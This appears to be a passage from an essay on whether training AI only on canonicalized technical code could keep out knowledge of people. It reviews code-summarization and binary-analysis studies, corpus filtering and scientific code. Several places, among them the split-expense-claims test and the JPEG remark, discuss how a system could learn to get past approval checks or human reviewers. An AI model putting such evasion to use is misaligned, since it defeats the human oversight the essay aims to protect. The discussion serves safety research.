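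Removing names takes less information out of contest code, where the median variable name is about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval. The purpose of contest code is also easier to see. One LiveCodeBench function turns a string into a palindrome, and the models described it correctly with or without the names, because its purpose is the same as what its steps compute. The steady scores show that models can still tell what nameless code computes, but they provide little evidence about whether models can tell what people use it for.

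One example is a program for Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares on a grid and tries to avoid hidden mines, using numbers that count the mines next to each square. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how to win it. After the renaming, it could still follow the mechanics, describing line by line the changes to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, but it never mentioned a game. Le and colleagues often saw this kind of narration on ClassEval.

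Renaming can also hurt a model's performance without hiding anything about a program's purpose. Le and colleagues asked models to predict the output of the more complex programs, which doesn't depend on names. When placeholders replaced the names, GPT-4o's success rate still fell from 76.6 to 70.2 per cent on ClassEval and from 82.9 to 75.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Some of the loss in the summaries may therefore come from models handling odd names badly. This probably doesn't explain most of the loss, because the LiveCodeBench summaries barely changed while predictions on the same collection got worse. The misleading names are a separate problem because they may have made some summaries wrong, and canonicalization would never add a false clue.

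The renamed programs probably still contained some English. Le and colleagues don't say how they handled text strings, but all four methods change only names, so the strings presumably stayed. Python's built-in functions, such as `min`, also had to keep their names for the programs to run. Removing the strings might have lowered the scores further.

### Stripped binaries

Compiling and stripping a program removes more than renaming does, because it also removes variable types. Reverse engineers study such programs without the source code, often to find out whether a file is malicious. Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could help them. They compiled and stripped 12 open-source projects, used a decompiler to turn the machine code back into rough C, and selected 2,000 functions. Sixteen models,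 released between 2022 and early 2024, then guessed each function's original name.

The score for a guessed function name combines the percentage of its words that appear in the real name with the percentage of the real name's words that appear in the guess. For `getUserMessage`, the guess `get_message` scores 100 on the first and 67 on the second, which combine to 80. The best model, CodeLlama-34b, averaged 26.75 on code for ordinary 64-bit PCs. The best of the older specialized systems averaged about 11.

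The compiler's optimization level made almost no difference to the models' average score, which stayed between 20.5 and 20.8 at all four levels, even though these levels can change a function's structure a great deal. This suggests that once the names are gone, further restructuring hides little from language models.

The words left in a function mattered much more, and scores rose substantially with the number of strings and surviving names. In one case, Shang and colleagues gave ChatGPT two functions from a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. At first, ChatGPT only listed the functions' operations. When they added the function that called these two, which still contained a few names, ChatGPT correctly described the original two as decompressing data.

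ChatGPT also wrote the best summaries in this study, but the comparison favoured it because the scores measured how closely each summary's wording matched a reference summary that ChatGPT had written from the original source code. Three experts did check the reference summaries.

Later models did better. In *ReCopilot*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) for reverse engineering. They tested it on 1,038 stripped functions and scored its guessed names mainly by how much of the real name each guess recovered. They used a language model to score its summaries with four yes-or-no questions about coverage, accuracy, misleading content and readability.

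| Model | Function names | Variable names | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.57 | 24.07 | 50.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.20 | 18.21 | 56.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.63 | 25.36 | 66.32 |
| ReCopilot | 50.59 | 43.50 | 65.21 |

These figures aren't comparable with those of Shang and colleagues, because the functions and the scoring differ. The models also had more help, because Chen and colleagues gave every model in the table some of the functions that call the target or that it calls, preferring those that still contained meaningful names or many text strings. A strict canonicalizer would remove much of that help.

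The most recent results come from *BinXSight*, which describes a tool that uses a language model to summarize whole stripped programs. The tool sorts a program's functions into groups that seem to work together, summarizes the most important groups and combines the results. The researchers tested it on 110 programs, 19 of them malicious. With GPT-5.4, its summaries had an average similarity of 0.61 to reference descriptions, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for five simpler methods. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same. The score measures how close two texts are in meaning, not the percentage of statements that are correct. After examining the programs themselves, 27 reverse engineers and doctoral students rated the summaries on five questions, with averages of 7 to 8 out of 10.

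Grouping functions helps because a program's purpose is often visible only across several of them. Mirai is a malicious program that takes over devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic. When a language model summarized Mirai's functions one at a time, the summaries identified only network requests, but when the functions were grouped, the summary described the whole attack. Another program in the test undoes the damage of ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment for their return. Its central function looked like encryption when viewed alone, but the surrounding code showed that it decrypts the files.

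The tool also guesses function names by comparing the stripped code with 57 million functions whose names are known. Without these guesses, its average similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.58. One program in the test runs a language model, and a guessed name containing "softmax", a calculation common in neural networks, helped the tool identify it. Without that name, the tool described the same part of the program as numerical computation, which was true but left out what the numbers were for.

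Apart from the malware, these three studies mostly used technical software such as video tools, databases and encryption libraries. A function called `AES_encrypt` has a purpose that programmers can state without mentioning people. None of the studies was designed to test whether a model can recognize overtime or a tax band in stripped code, and the results for encryption and compression may be a poor guide to that.

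### The effect of prior human text

All of these models could draw on text about people in their training data. GPT-4o had to match a nameless program to a game already described in that text, so it didn't need to infer from code that people play games or that Minesweeper exists. A model that recognizes a 40-hour threshold as overtime would likewise be matching code to a concept from its training text, and its success wouldn't show that payroll code can teach anyone what overtime is.

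The test programs may also have been in the models' training data. Le and colleagues checked for this by giving the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o still gave the old published output for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with lookalike names and 2 with misleading names. The original names seem to have helped the model recall answers from training, and renaming reduced this but did not eliminate it. The programs in *BinXSight* include Bash, SQLite and OpenSSL, which programmers have discussed online for decades, so a model could describe them at length after recognizing a small part.

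To connect code with human language, Chen and colleagues started with a model trained on ordinary text and code, then trained it on another 36 billion tokens, or word fragments. About 5 billion came from Wikipedia, the programming forum Stack Overflow and security papers. Another 21 billion came from examples that paired a stripped function with its original source and a plain-language comment. Without this additional training, the model scored 32.98 instead of 43.50 on variable names and 46.66 instead of 50.59 on function names.

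Given these measurements, a developer who adds canonicalized code to ordinary training data should expect the model to recover much of what the programs are for, and newer models will probably recover more. The measurements don't show how much a model would recover under STEM AI, the proposal to train only on technical material, because the models tested were trained on ordinary data.

The test scores can't serve as an upper limit for that proposal either. A model trained without any English would score zero on its summaries, even if it had learned a lot of the structure, including exactly where a claim has to go for approval. The tests mainly measure whether a model recognizes the subject. Of the three claims in the dispute about meaning, that one may matter least for safety.

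### Models that learned without human text

In 2018 Tal Ben-Nun, Alice Jakobovits and Torsten Hoefler trained a small neural network on compiler intermediate representation in which they had replaced names and constants with generic markers. They then used what it had learned to build a classifier for student solutions to 104 programming exercises. The classifier assigned about 95 per cent of the solutions to the right exercise, compared with less than 1 per cent expected from guessing.

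This shows that a system can learn to group programs by the job they do without reading any human text. But the researchers supplied the groups, and you can't tell from a label such as "exercise 17" whether it involves wages or prime numbers. Solutions to the same exercise also behave alike, so the classifier only needed to detect similar computation. The researchers' method also removed constants, so it would have replaced both the 40 and the 184,500 in a payroll program with the same marker.

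To study what a language model represents internally, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained one from scratch on random programs in Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around a grid. Their work was first released in 2023. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. The model was trained only to predict the next symbol.

Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. As the language model's training went on, the probe predicted the robot's position and direction partway through a program with increasing accuracy. The probe might have inferred these states from the instructions, so they gave the instructions different meanings and trained a new probe to predict the resulting states. The new probe was less accurate, which suggests that the model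 itself had represented the original states.

The Karel experiment is good evidence that a model can learn about the world a program acts on, at least when that world is small and the training data includes inputs and outputs. By contrast, the learner in Bender and Koller's thought experiment about Java has only the code, without inputs and outputs. Karel's world is also unusually simple. It contains only a robot, walls and markers, and the programs and examples define it completely, whereas a payroll program works on a few numbers from a much larger world.

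### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model from scratch on canonicalized versions of real software and then tested what it had learned about people. The length of the working week would be a good fact to test first, because payroll programs use it repeatedly.

The researchers would need a large collection of programs, including plenty of business software. They would canonicalize the code but keep a private copy of the originals to identify which programs do what. In one version of the collection, they would also replace text strings with numbers, which changes the programs' behaviour but isolates what the model can learn from the arithmetic. The model would have to start from random values. Its tokenizer, the component that splits code into units, would have to be built from the rewritten code, because a ready-made tokenizer has common English words among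 its units.

A model without English can't answer a question about working hours, but it can complete a program. The researchers could give it this fragment:

```
stop with an error if any of a1 to a7 is more than 24
a = a1 + a2 + a3 + a4 + a5 + a6 + a7
t = a - ?
```

Researchers would measure how much probability the model gives to 40 in the original fragment, which has seven inputs and a limit of 24, then repeat the test with nine inputs or a limit of 30. If 40 is just as likely in the changed versions, the model has learned only that 40 is a common number. If 40 is much more likely in the original, the model has connected it with seven quantities that can't exceed 24.

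Randomizing the constants would show where the model got the number. Before training, the researchers would find every 40-hour overtime rule in the collection and replace the 40 with a number drawn at random from 32 to 48, excluding 40. They would also have to change related constants and the expected results in test files to match. For example, many American payroll programs use 2,080 hours for a working year, which is 52 weeks of 40 hours, so a collection with a 37-hour week would need 1,924.

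Suppose researchers train five models this way, each on a collection with its own randomly drawn number. A model that learned the rule from its collection should prefer that collection's number. With 16 possible numbers, the chance that all five models match by luck is 1 in 16^5, or about one in a million. If the models keep answering 40, the real rule has leaked in through something the researchers missed. In a further control, the researchers would give every program a different number, and a model trained on that collection should have no strong preference.

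If the model was too small, failing to find the number for the working week would mean little. So the researchers would also test for a technical regularity that appears about as often in the code, such as the size of a common data block. If the model had learned that but not the working week, they could more reasonably conclude that the rule is hard to learn from code of this kind.

Even a clear success would show only that the model had learned a number and its place in a structure. To test how close this comes to a general idea of people, the researchers could train a probe to separate payroll programs from device drivers, then try it on chat programs and video software. If it worked there, the model would represent something payroll and chat have in common. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of the result came from the probe. The researchers could also vary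 the number of labelled examples to measure how few are needed to connect the model's knowledge to human subjects.

The computing time seems manageable. Chen and colleagues used about 7,100 hours of processor (GPU) time to train their model, so five runs of that size would take about 35,500 hours, and smaller models might be enough. Suitable code could be harder to find. They gathered more than 100 million compiled functions from about 11,000 projects, but nearly all of them came from collections of Linux software, which probably include little payroll code.

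A test of behaviour would be more informative about safety than the working-week test. The researchers could give a trained model the expenses program that sends claims above 500 to a manager, with its names removed, and reward the model whenever the result is 1. They could then do the same with a model whose training data contained no approval rules. If the first model learned to split large claims much sooner than the second, it would have learned something useful for avoiding human checks from code alone.

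## Whether a collection of real programs can be free of human content

To build a human-free corpus from real software, a developer would have to find programs with nothing about people in them, or remove that content from programs that have it. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, sorted programs into classes that give a first idea of where to look. He was trying to explain why software needs so much maintenance, which *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) put at about 70 per cent of American spending on programs in 1977.

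### Lehman's three classes

The definitions and examples in this table follow Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017).

| Class | What defines it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-type | A formal specification states exactly what the program must do | The lowest common multiple of two integers; the eight queens puzzle; the dining philosophers |
| P-type | The problem may have a precise statement, but the solution has to approximate the real world | Playing chess |
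| E-type | The program mechanizes a human or societal activity | Operating systems, business administration, inventory management, stock trading |

The dining philosophers puzzle is about how programs can share resources without getting stuck. Its philosophers, who share forks around a table and each need two to eat, are people in name only. Chess is P-type because choosing a move is difficult. In principle a program could examine every possible continuation and pick the best move, but there are far too many, so programmers have to settle for approximations and judge them by how well the program plays.

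An E-type program changes the activity it describes. A blog summary of Lehman's paper, also titled *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, quotes him as saying that such a program "has become a part of the world it models" and therefore contains, at least conceptually, a model of itself and of the consequences of running it. For example, a bank's check for groups of deposits just below the $10,000 reporting limit describes behavior that arose because earlier code reports larger sums.

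Lehman's classes describe how you judge whether a program is right, not what it is about, so the S-type programs are not the same as the human-free ones. According to Expressions of Change, an S-type problem may relate directly to the outside world as long as its definition is complete. The late-fee function fits this description once the library has written down its policy, because the function is correct if it follows the policy exactly. A weather forecast, by contrast, is an approximation of the real world, yet it need not involve people.

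The boundaries between program types are also loose. *Applying “Laws” of Software Evolution* (2024) argues that even basic Unix commands are E-type, because so many people depend on them. Wide use doesn't seem to put people into the code of a command that counts lines. But `cal`, which prints a calendar, traditionally leaves out 3 to 13 September 1752, because Britain and its colonies skipped those dates when they changed calendars.

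Large programs are the least likely to be free of human content. Belady and Lehman's *The Characteristics of Large Systems* calls a program large if it "reflects within itself a variety of human interests and activities", regardless of its number of instructions. By that definition, no large program can be free of human content, so a developer would have to look for small programs or parts of large ones.

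### What two large collections contain

The Stack v2 is a public collection of source code for training language models. It was built by BigCode, an open collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). Most of the code comes from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, from which BigCode took the latest archived version of every GitHub project. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) gives its full size as about 67.5 terabytes.

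BigCode trained its largest model on a much smaller selection of about 913 billion tokens, of which 775 billion came from source files in 619 languages. The other 15 per cent included bug discussions, reviews of proposed changes, Stack Overflow, research papers and Wikipedia. A developer who wanted no human content would immediately drop all of these.

The source files themselves contain a lot of prose. Lozhkov and colleagues list 1,923 gigabytes of training files for 32 popular languages. The largest share, 244 gigabytes, is Markdown, which programmers mostly use for documentation. PHP, used mainly to run websites, accounts for 184 gigabytes, and Fortran, used for scientific calculation, accounts for less than 4.

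These tables sort the material by language and source, which gives only a rough idea of what the programs do. A payroll system and a prime-number search, both written in Java, would count towards the same 200 gigabytes.

*ComPile* is closer to what a canonicalizer would produce, because it consists of compiler intermediate representation. Grossman, Paehler and colleagues (2023) built whole catalogues of software packages and saved the code from an early stage of compilation. The public version is about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 2.8 terabytes of text, although another table in the paper lists 1.9 terabytes. Rust programs make up 55 per cent of the text, Julia programs 39 per cent, and C, C++ and Swift programs the rest.

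ComPile probably has less human content than The Stack v2 because of its sources. Package catalogues mostly hold components for other programmers to reuse, such as a routine for reading a file format, and one catalogue, Spack, specializes in high-performance computing. An employer's payroll system is unlikely to appear in any of them. But ComPile also includes the Chromium and Firefox web browsers and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Even the kernel, a highly technical program, includes assumptions about whom people trust, because it has separate permissions for reading or changing each file for the owner, a group and everyone else.

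ComPile is also sorted by language, and Grossman and colleagues warn that it does not represent how people use these compilers in general. It is not fully canonicalized either. They kept debugging information where it was present, and in one of their examples a function that adds two numbers is still called `sum` after translation.

### Filtering out whole subjects

A developer could try to identify and discard the programs that concern people. BigCode's existing filters do nearly the opposite, because they remove data and machine output and leave a collection richer in language. They discard most files in which letters make up less than a quarter of the characters, and they keep a web page only if at least a fifth of it is visible text. A separate tool replaces names, email addresses and passwords, which protects individuals but leaves every pay rule and ban in the code.

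BigCode removed one kind of program, malicious software, because of what it does. A virus scanner checked 654 million files and found 59,442 matches, or 0.009 per cent. Such scanners rely on a list of malicious programs that somebody has already identified, and nobody could compile a similar list of every program that concerns people.

A language model could make the judgement instead. Suppose a collection has 100 million functions, 30 per cent of which concern human affairs, and the model catches 99 per cent of those. These numbers are invented, and 99 per cent is generous given how poorly models recognize code without names. The model would remove 29.7 million functions and leave 300,000. If it also rejected 5 per cent of the other 70 million by mistake, the developer would lose 3.5 million harmless functions, and about one in 220 of the remaining functions would still concern human affairs.

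What a system could learn from the 300,000 depends on how often each fact occurs. If the filter misses each function independently with a chance of 1 in 100, the results are:

| Functions that contain the fact | Expected number left | Chance that none is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 30,000 | 300 | practically 0 |

The filter works well on one company's peculiar holiday rule but badly on the 40-hour week. This is bad for safety, because common facts would be more useful to a system than rare ones for influencing people in general.

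Running more filters would help only if they missed different functions. Three independent filters of this quality would leave about 30 functions out of 30 million, but the functions that one filter misses are likely to be hard for the others too. For example, the two lines that could calculate either wages or a water bill contain nothing for any filter to detect.

The developer should at least filter before canonicalizing, while the code still has its names and comments, and should judge whole projects instead of single functions. A payroll project usually has a title and a description, so the filter could reject the two ambiguous lines along with everything around them. This would also discard more harmless functions, since a payroll project also contains code for sorting lists and reading files.

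Work on filtering ordinary text gives some reason for optimism. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims in its full title that filtering training data builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. If a model has never learned about a subject, someone who wants to misuse it has to teach it that subject, which should be harder than getting a model that already knows the subject to stop refusing to answer.

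This is probably harder to achieve with code than with text. A text on a technical subject needs the vocabulary of that subject, and the vocabulary survives a change of style. One prompt in *Deep Ignorance* instructs a language model to turn a scientific document into a lecture while keeping all the technical terms and figures, and a filter could still search the lecture for those terms. Canonicalized payroll code has no such terms to search for. Human affairs are also much broader than a single scientific topic. A model trained without one topic is still useful for almost everything else, whereas removing everything about people from The Stack v2 would take out a large part of what programmers write.

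The threat also differs, because a safeguard against tampering has to withstand an outsider with a limited amount of new training data, while the worry in STEM AI is that the system itself will put together what the filter missed.

### Cutting programs into functions

According to the blog summary of *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, Lehman held that you can always keep dividing a P-type or E-type program until every module could be an S-type program. This seems to offer a way to remove the human content from a collection of programs. If that content lay only in how the modules fit together, a developer could split every program into its modules, shuffle them and discard the plan for assembling them.

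The payroll function shows how far this can go. Every comparison in its rewritten form is an instance of one of two general operations:

```
f1(x, k) = x - k if x > k, otherwise 0
f2(x, k) = x if x < k, otherwise k
```

`f1` gives the amount by which one number exceeds another, and `f2` gives the smaller of two numbers. With `t1` for the week's hours, `b` for the hourly rate and `c` for the year's pay so far, the rest of the function is:

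```
t2 = f1(t1, 40)
t3 = b * (t1 - t2) + 1.5 * b * t2
t5 = f2(t3, f1(184500, c))
t7 = f2(t3, f1(c + t3, 200000))
return t3 - 0.062 * t5 - (0.0145 * (t3 - t7) + 0.0235 * t7)
```

Neither `f1` nor `f2` has anything to do with people. All the law is in the five lines that combine them. A developer who discarded those lines would have two functions free of human content, but splitting up a water bill program, a thermostat program or many others would produce the same two functions. If 100 million functions were split this finely, they might reduce to a short list of elementary operations. A system trained on that list would learn very little about writing software, which is largely a matter of deciding how to combine such operations.

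The combining code has so much human content because it often does what a clerk used to do. Belady and Lehman describe how early programmers wrote a separate program for each calculation, while people decided what to run next, dealt with exceptions and carried results from one program to another. Later programmers moved these jobs into the software.

In practice a developer would use functions that programmers had already written, and these are much less tidy. One programmer passes the 40 to a general function like `f1`, while another writes an overtime function with the 40 inside it. Lehman's remark doesn't exclude the overtime function, since an S-type program's specification can be a human rule, so the modules can all be S-type and still contain information about how long people work.

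Shuffling hides any purpose that is visible only across a group of functions, as with the Mirai malware. It also separates each rule from the rest of its owner's software, so a reader can no longer tell that the employer with a 38-hour week also pays double on Sundays. But it doesn't change how often each rule appears. If 7,000 of 10,000 overtime functions use a 40-hour week, the same 7,000 use it after shuffling, and a learner can still find out that 40 hours is normal.

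Removing duplicates would hide some of these frequencies. Grossman and colleagues compared programs using a fingerprint that ignores most differences that don't affect meaning, and found that functions repeat much more within a language than between languages. They suspect one reason is common idioms, such as tiny functions that only read or set a value. If the developer kept one copy of each distinct function, 7,000 identical overtime functions would become one. But functions that mix overtime with something else would all remain, because no two are quite the same.

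Unusual constants make it possible to regroup some related functions. Suppose 5,000 functions in the collection of 100 million use 184,500 as the Social Security cap, and one unrelated function in a million contains the same number by accident. That makes about 100 accidental matches, so 98 per cent of the functions containing 184,500 concern the cap. A learner that grouped them by this number could find that many also contain 0.062. The number 40 is much less useful. If one unrelated function in 200 contains it, there are 500,000 accidental matches, and 5,000 overtime functions would make up only 1 per cent of the functions containing 40.

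Text labels connect functions even more reliably than numbers do. Any function that handles Matrix's list of ignored users has to contain `m.ignored_user_list`, wherever the developer puts it. Calls to other functions would also help a learner with the reconstruction. The developer could remove them, but many functions would then do nothing.

### Changing the numbers and the rules

The developer could change the constants that reveal so much about human activity. The lower limit on what canonicalization leaves behind applies only to tools that preserve behaviour, so a tool that replaces every overtime threshold with a random number can remove all the information in the threshold. The resulting programs would calculate pay incorrectly, but that wouldn't matter because nobody would use them for payroll.

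To hide a number that the real programs share, the tool would have to change it in nearly all of them. If every real program used 40 and the tool replaced it in half of them with a whole number drawn at random from 32 to 48, about 53 per cent would still contain 40 and each of the other numbers would appear in about 3 per cent, so a learner could easily identify 40 as the real one.

The tool also has to identify which numbers come from people. Changing the 40 in a payroll program does no technical harm, but changing a number in a program that decompresses files will probably stop it from working. This requires a filter like the one that left 300,000 functions behind, but applied to individual numbers instead of whole functions. Related numbers must also change together, because a learner could calculate the original 40 from an overlooked working year of 2,080 hours.

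Lehman's classes help predict how much damage the changes would do. A lowest-common-multiple program with a random number in it is wrong, because mathematics fixes the answer. The correctness of an E-type program depends on how well it works in the world, and a payroll program with a 43-hour week would work well in a country that had one. A system could learn from it how to add up hours, apply a threshold and reject impossible input. The system would get the law wrong, but a user who needed real payroll software could supply the correct figures.

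Invented details cause more problems in programs that communicate with other software. A system that learned invented Matrix labels or time zones would write programs that don't work with anyone else's. People decided what these labels and time zones would be, and working software now depends on those decisions.

The developer would also have to replace the expected results in each program's tests. Recording the changed program's output would be easy, but the program would then pass its tests even if the change had broken it. For the tests to be reliable, someone would have to work out the right answers for an imaginary country separately, as lawyers at the French tax authority do for France.

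Random numbers also leave the structure of a rule intact. A system that sees thousands of expenses programs with different limits can't learn any real company's limit, but it can still learn that only large claims get checked. To remove that as well, the tool could reverse the comparison in half of the programs, so that small claims go to the manager as often as large ones. The reversed programs would still run, but they would be a little less like what a sensible person would write. If the tool did this to every rule in a tax program, the brackets, exemptions and checks would contradict each other, and the system would have little chance of learning how a competent programmer organizes complicated rules.

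### Human-free as a matter of degree

No combination of these methods removes all human content from a large collection of working programs. A developer could still aim for a collection with much less of it, but would have to decide which facts about people matter enough to justify losing useful code.

If 0.1 per cent of the 100 million functions contain the facts most useful to a deceiver, such as those in fraud checks and spam filters, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them would reduce 100,000 functions to 1,000. To be safer, the developer could discard whole projects without losing much of the collection. Removing such a narrow target is also more like filtering a single topic from text. The main drawback is that the system would be worse at writing secure software, since its training data would include very little of it.

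Even a perfect filter might not remove the lesson of the expenses program. Many memory allocators, which supply programs with working memory, handle small requests themselves and pass larger ones to the operating system. With the names removed, this code has the same form as code that sends large expense claims to a manager. Networking code divides long messages into packets, often of no more than 1,500 bytes, because larger ones may not get through. A system could learn from these two programs, neither of which involves people, that a limit applies to each piece separately and that splitting something up is a way to stay below it.

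## Numerical kernels, scientific code and generated programs

A developer who can't filter descriptions of human activity out of ordinary software could instead keep only mathematical and scientific code. Numerical kernels, which are short routines for operations such as matrix multiplication, are a natural place to start. Scientists and engineers across fields use the same few libraries of them, including BLAS and LAPACK for linear algebra and FFTW for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies.

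### Linear algebra and Fourier transforms

The core of a fast matrix-multiplication kernel looks something like this:

```
for each 32 × 32 block of c, and each matching pair of blocks of a and b:
    for every i, j and k from 0 to 31:
        c[i][j] = c[i][j] + a[i][k] * b[k][j]
```

The last line is the definition of matrix multiplication, but the 32 comes from the hardware. A processor works fastest on numbers in its cache, a small memory that often holds 32,768 bytes. Three 32 × 32 blocks of 8-byte numbers take 24,576 bytes and fit, while three 64 × 64 blocks would take 98,304 bytes and be too big. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the block size changes only the speed, so a canonicalizer that ignores running time could remove it. On each computer, FFTW times several ways to do the same transform and keeps the fastest.

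A standards committee chose the layout of the 8 bytes in 1985, giving 1 bit to the sign, 11 to the size and 52 to the digits as a compromise between range and precision. The standard has also included decimal formats since 2008, which suit the way people write prices, in tenths and hundredths. Binary fractions can't represent most of these exactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3 in the usual format. A developer could remove the decimal routines, and also the English error message that the reference version of BLAS prints when a caller supplies an illegal value.

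The code of a numerical kernel can contain no trace of its purpose, as the fast Fourier transform shows. In the early 1960s the physicist Richard Garwin wanted a quick way to compute Fourier transforms to help detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic recordings. He told James Cooley, who wrote the program, that it was for studying a helium crystal. Cooley's routine was correct for both uses, and nothing in it favours one over the other.

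### Physics solvers and the choice of problems

One kernel may reveal nothing about its owners when a collection of them reveals a good deal. The Livermore loops are 24 short pieces of Fortran that Frank McMahon put together at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to compare the speed of computers. The first, with shorter names, is:

```
x[k] = q + y[k] * (r * z[k+10] + t * z[k+11])
```

This line comes from a calculation of fluid flow. Other loops calculate the pressure of matter at a given density and energy, the movement of particles through material, and the radiation that hot objects give off. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and simulating one requires these calculations, but so does simulating a star. A reader who knew what governments spend money on would correctly guess that the code was for weapons, while a system trained only on code would learn that these calculations tend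 to occur together.

Physics code also contains smaller traces of human activity. Chemists list the properties of substances at 298.15 kelvin (25 °C), about the temperature of a comfortable room. Many solvers use a pressure of 101,325 pascals, which is the air pressure at sea level, near where most people live. These facts would hardly help anyone deceive a reviewer. If the aim is only to keep out dangerous knowledge, physics solvers are probably fine.

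### Compression for human eyes and ears

A program that compresses a picture or a sound by discarding part of it has to choose what people won't miss, even though compression looks like pure mathematics. A JPEG encoder cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes the brightness of each block with an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. In the top row, the first number gives the average brightness and the other seven give the strength of finer and finer vertical stripes. The encoder divides each number by the corresponding entry in a table and rounds the result.

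The example table for brightness in the JPEG standard begins 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61. Here is what it does to the top row of an invented block:

| | Average | Stripes, coarse to fine | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the original | 240 | 60 | −34 | 30 | 20 | −15 | 12 | 9 |
| Table entry | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| Stored in the file | 15 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
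| After decoding | 240 | 55 | −30 | 32 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three finest patterns are gone. Rounding can change a number by at most half the table entry, so the table allows an error of 5 in one of the coarse patterns and 30.5 in the finest. These values come from experiments on what human viewers could see, so an animal with sharper eyes would need a different table. Human sight is less precise for colour, so the standard's example table for colour rounds more heavily, and every entry in the second half of its top row is 99.

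Each JPEG file carries its own table, so a program that only displays pictures doesn't need one built in. But it still has to turn brightness and colour signals back into red, green and blue, using the multipliers 1.402 and 1.772. You can calculate each colour's contribution to perceived brightness from these: 1 − 1.402/2 = 0.299 for red, 1 − 1.772/2 = 0.114 for blue, and the remaining 0.587 for green.

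MP3 encoders do the same for hearing. Many audio encoders use some version of this formula for the quietest audible tone, in decibels, at a frequency of f kilohertz:

T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula for the quietest sound a listener can hear gives about 23 decibels for a low hum at 0.1 kHz, −5 at 3.3 kHz, where the ear is most sensitive, and 51 at 15 kHz. The encoder can leave out anything quieter. It also models masking, in which a loud tone hides softer ones close to it in pitch.

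Constants such as those in the JPEG quantization table are facts about human bodies, like the button sizes and animation times in interface code, and a canonicalizer has to keep them. They would be more useful than a button size for getting past an audit, because the JPEG table is in effect a list of changes to a picture that a human reviewer will overlook.

Even lossless compression, which restores every bit, can depend on human language. Brotli, a lossless format that web browsers support, has a built-in dictionary of more than 13,000 common words and fragments from several human languages and from web pages. A Brotli decoder can't work without this dictionary, so a canonicalizer must keep it.

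### Scientific models of people

Some scientific code has people as its subject. The simplest model of an epidemic divides a population of N into those who can still catch a disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. The number of new infections a day is

β × S × I / N

where β depends on how often people meet and how easily the disease spreads. Without names, this could equally describe a chemical reaction in which one substance converts another into more of itself. Larger models are harder to misread. Many of them contain tables of how often people of each age meet people of every other age, and a widely used set comes from 7,290 Europeans who kept a diary of their contacts for a day. The Imperial College model that influenced British policy in March 2020 also needed figures for obedience. It assumed that 70 per cent of households would comply when someone with symptoms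 had to stay at home, and 50 per cent when the whole household did.

Radiation software multiplies the dose to each organ by a weight, such as 0.12 for the lungs, 0.04 for the thyroid and 0.01 for the skin, and adds up the results. A dose of 10 millisieverts to the lungs alone counts as 1.2 millisieverts to the whole body. The weights combine observed cancer rates with a judgement about how bad each cancer is.

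Economic models describe people most fully, because they include what people want. William Nordhaus's model of climate change reduced the weight of future welfare by 1.5 per cent a year, while Nicholas Stern's review for the British government used 0.1 per cent. After a century, welfare keeps 23 per cent of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and 90 per cent at Stern's. Choosing either rate means taking a moral position. Simulations of consumers may include the estimate by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Anyone who wants to influence people can use this by describing an offer as a way to avoid a loss.

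A developer who wanted a corpus without descriptions of human activity would have to exclude all of these. The developer therefore couldn't keep all scientific code, and keeping all numerical code would also carry some risk of including such descriptions.

### The cost of keeping only scientific code

Collections of scientific code are small, and the largest are not very scientific. *HPCorpus*, a collection for high-performance computing (HPC), the field that runs large calculations on many processors at once, has about 73 gigabytes of code. *Quantifying OpenMP* (2023), which introduced it, gives these figures:

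| Language | Projects | Gigabytes | Functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 144,522 | 46.23 | 87.8 million |
| C++ | 150,481 | 26.16 | 68.2 million |
| Fortran | 3,683 | 0.68 | 0.36 million |

That is less than 4 per cent of the 1,923 gigabytes that BigCode listed for 32 popular languages in its training files. The collectors took every C, C++ and Fortran file they could reach in public GitHub projects, whatever its purpose, so the collection also includes games and chat programs in C++. Fortran, which few people use outside science and engineering, makes up about 1 per cent of the total.

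*HPC-Coder* (2023) describes a narrower selection, limited to C and C++ projects with at least three stars from GitHub users and topic labels related to high-performance computing. Those labels depend on how owners describe their own work, and an epidemic simulator that runs on a supercomputer would qualify.

The researchers then trained an existing code model further on this selection. The resulting model could complete some parallel routines that general models of the time got wrong, and could add the instructions that divide a loop between processors. *MonoCoder* (2023) is closer to what a safety researcher would want, because its training data came from the C and C++ part of *HPCorpus* with the natural language taken out. Its developers removed the language because they thought English was unlikely to help with parallel programming. The small model did well for its size at predicting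 and writing parallel code.

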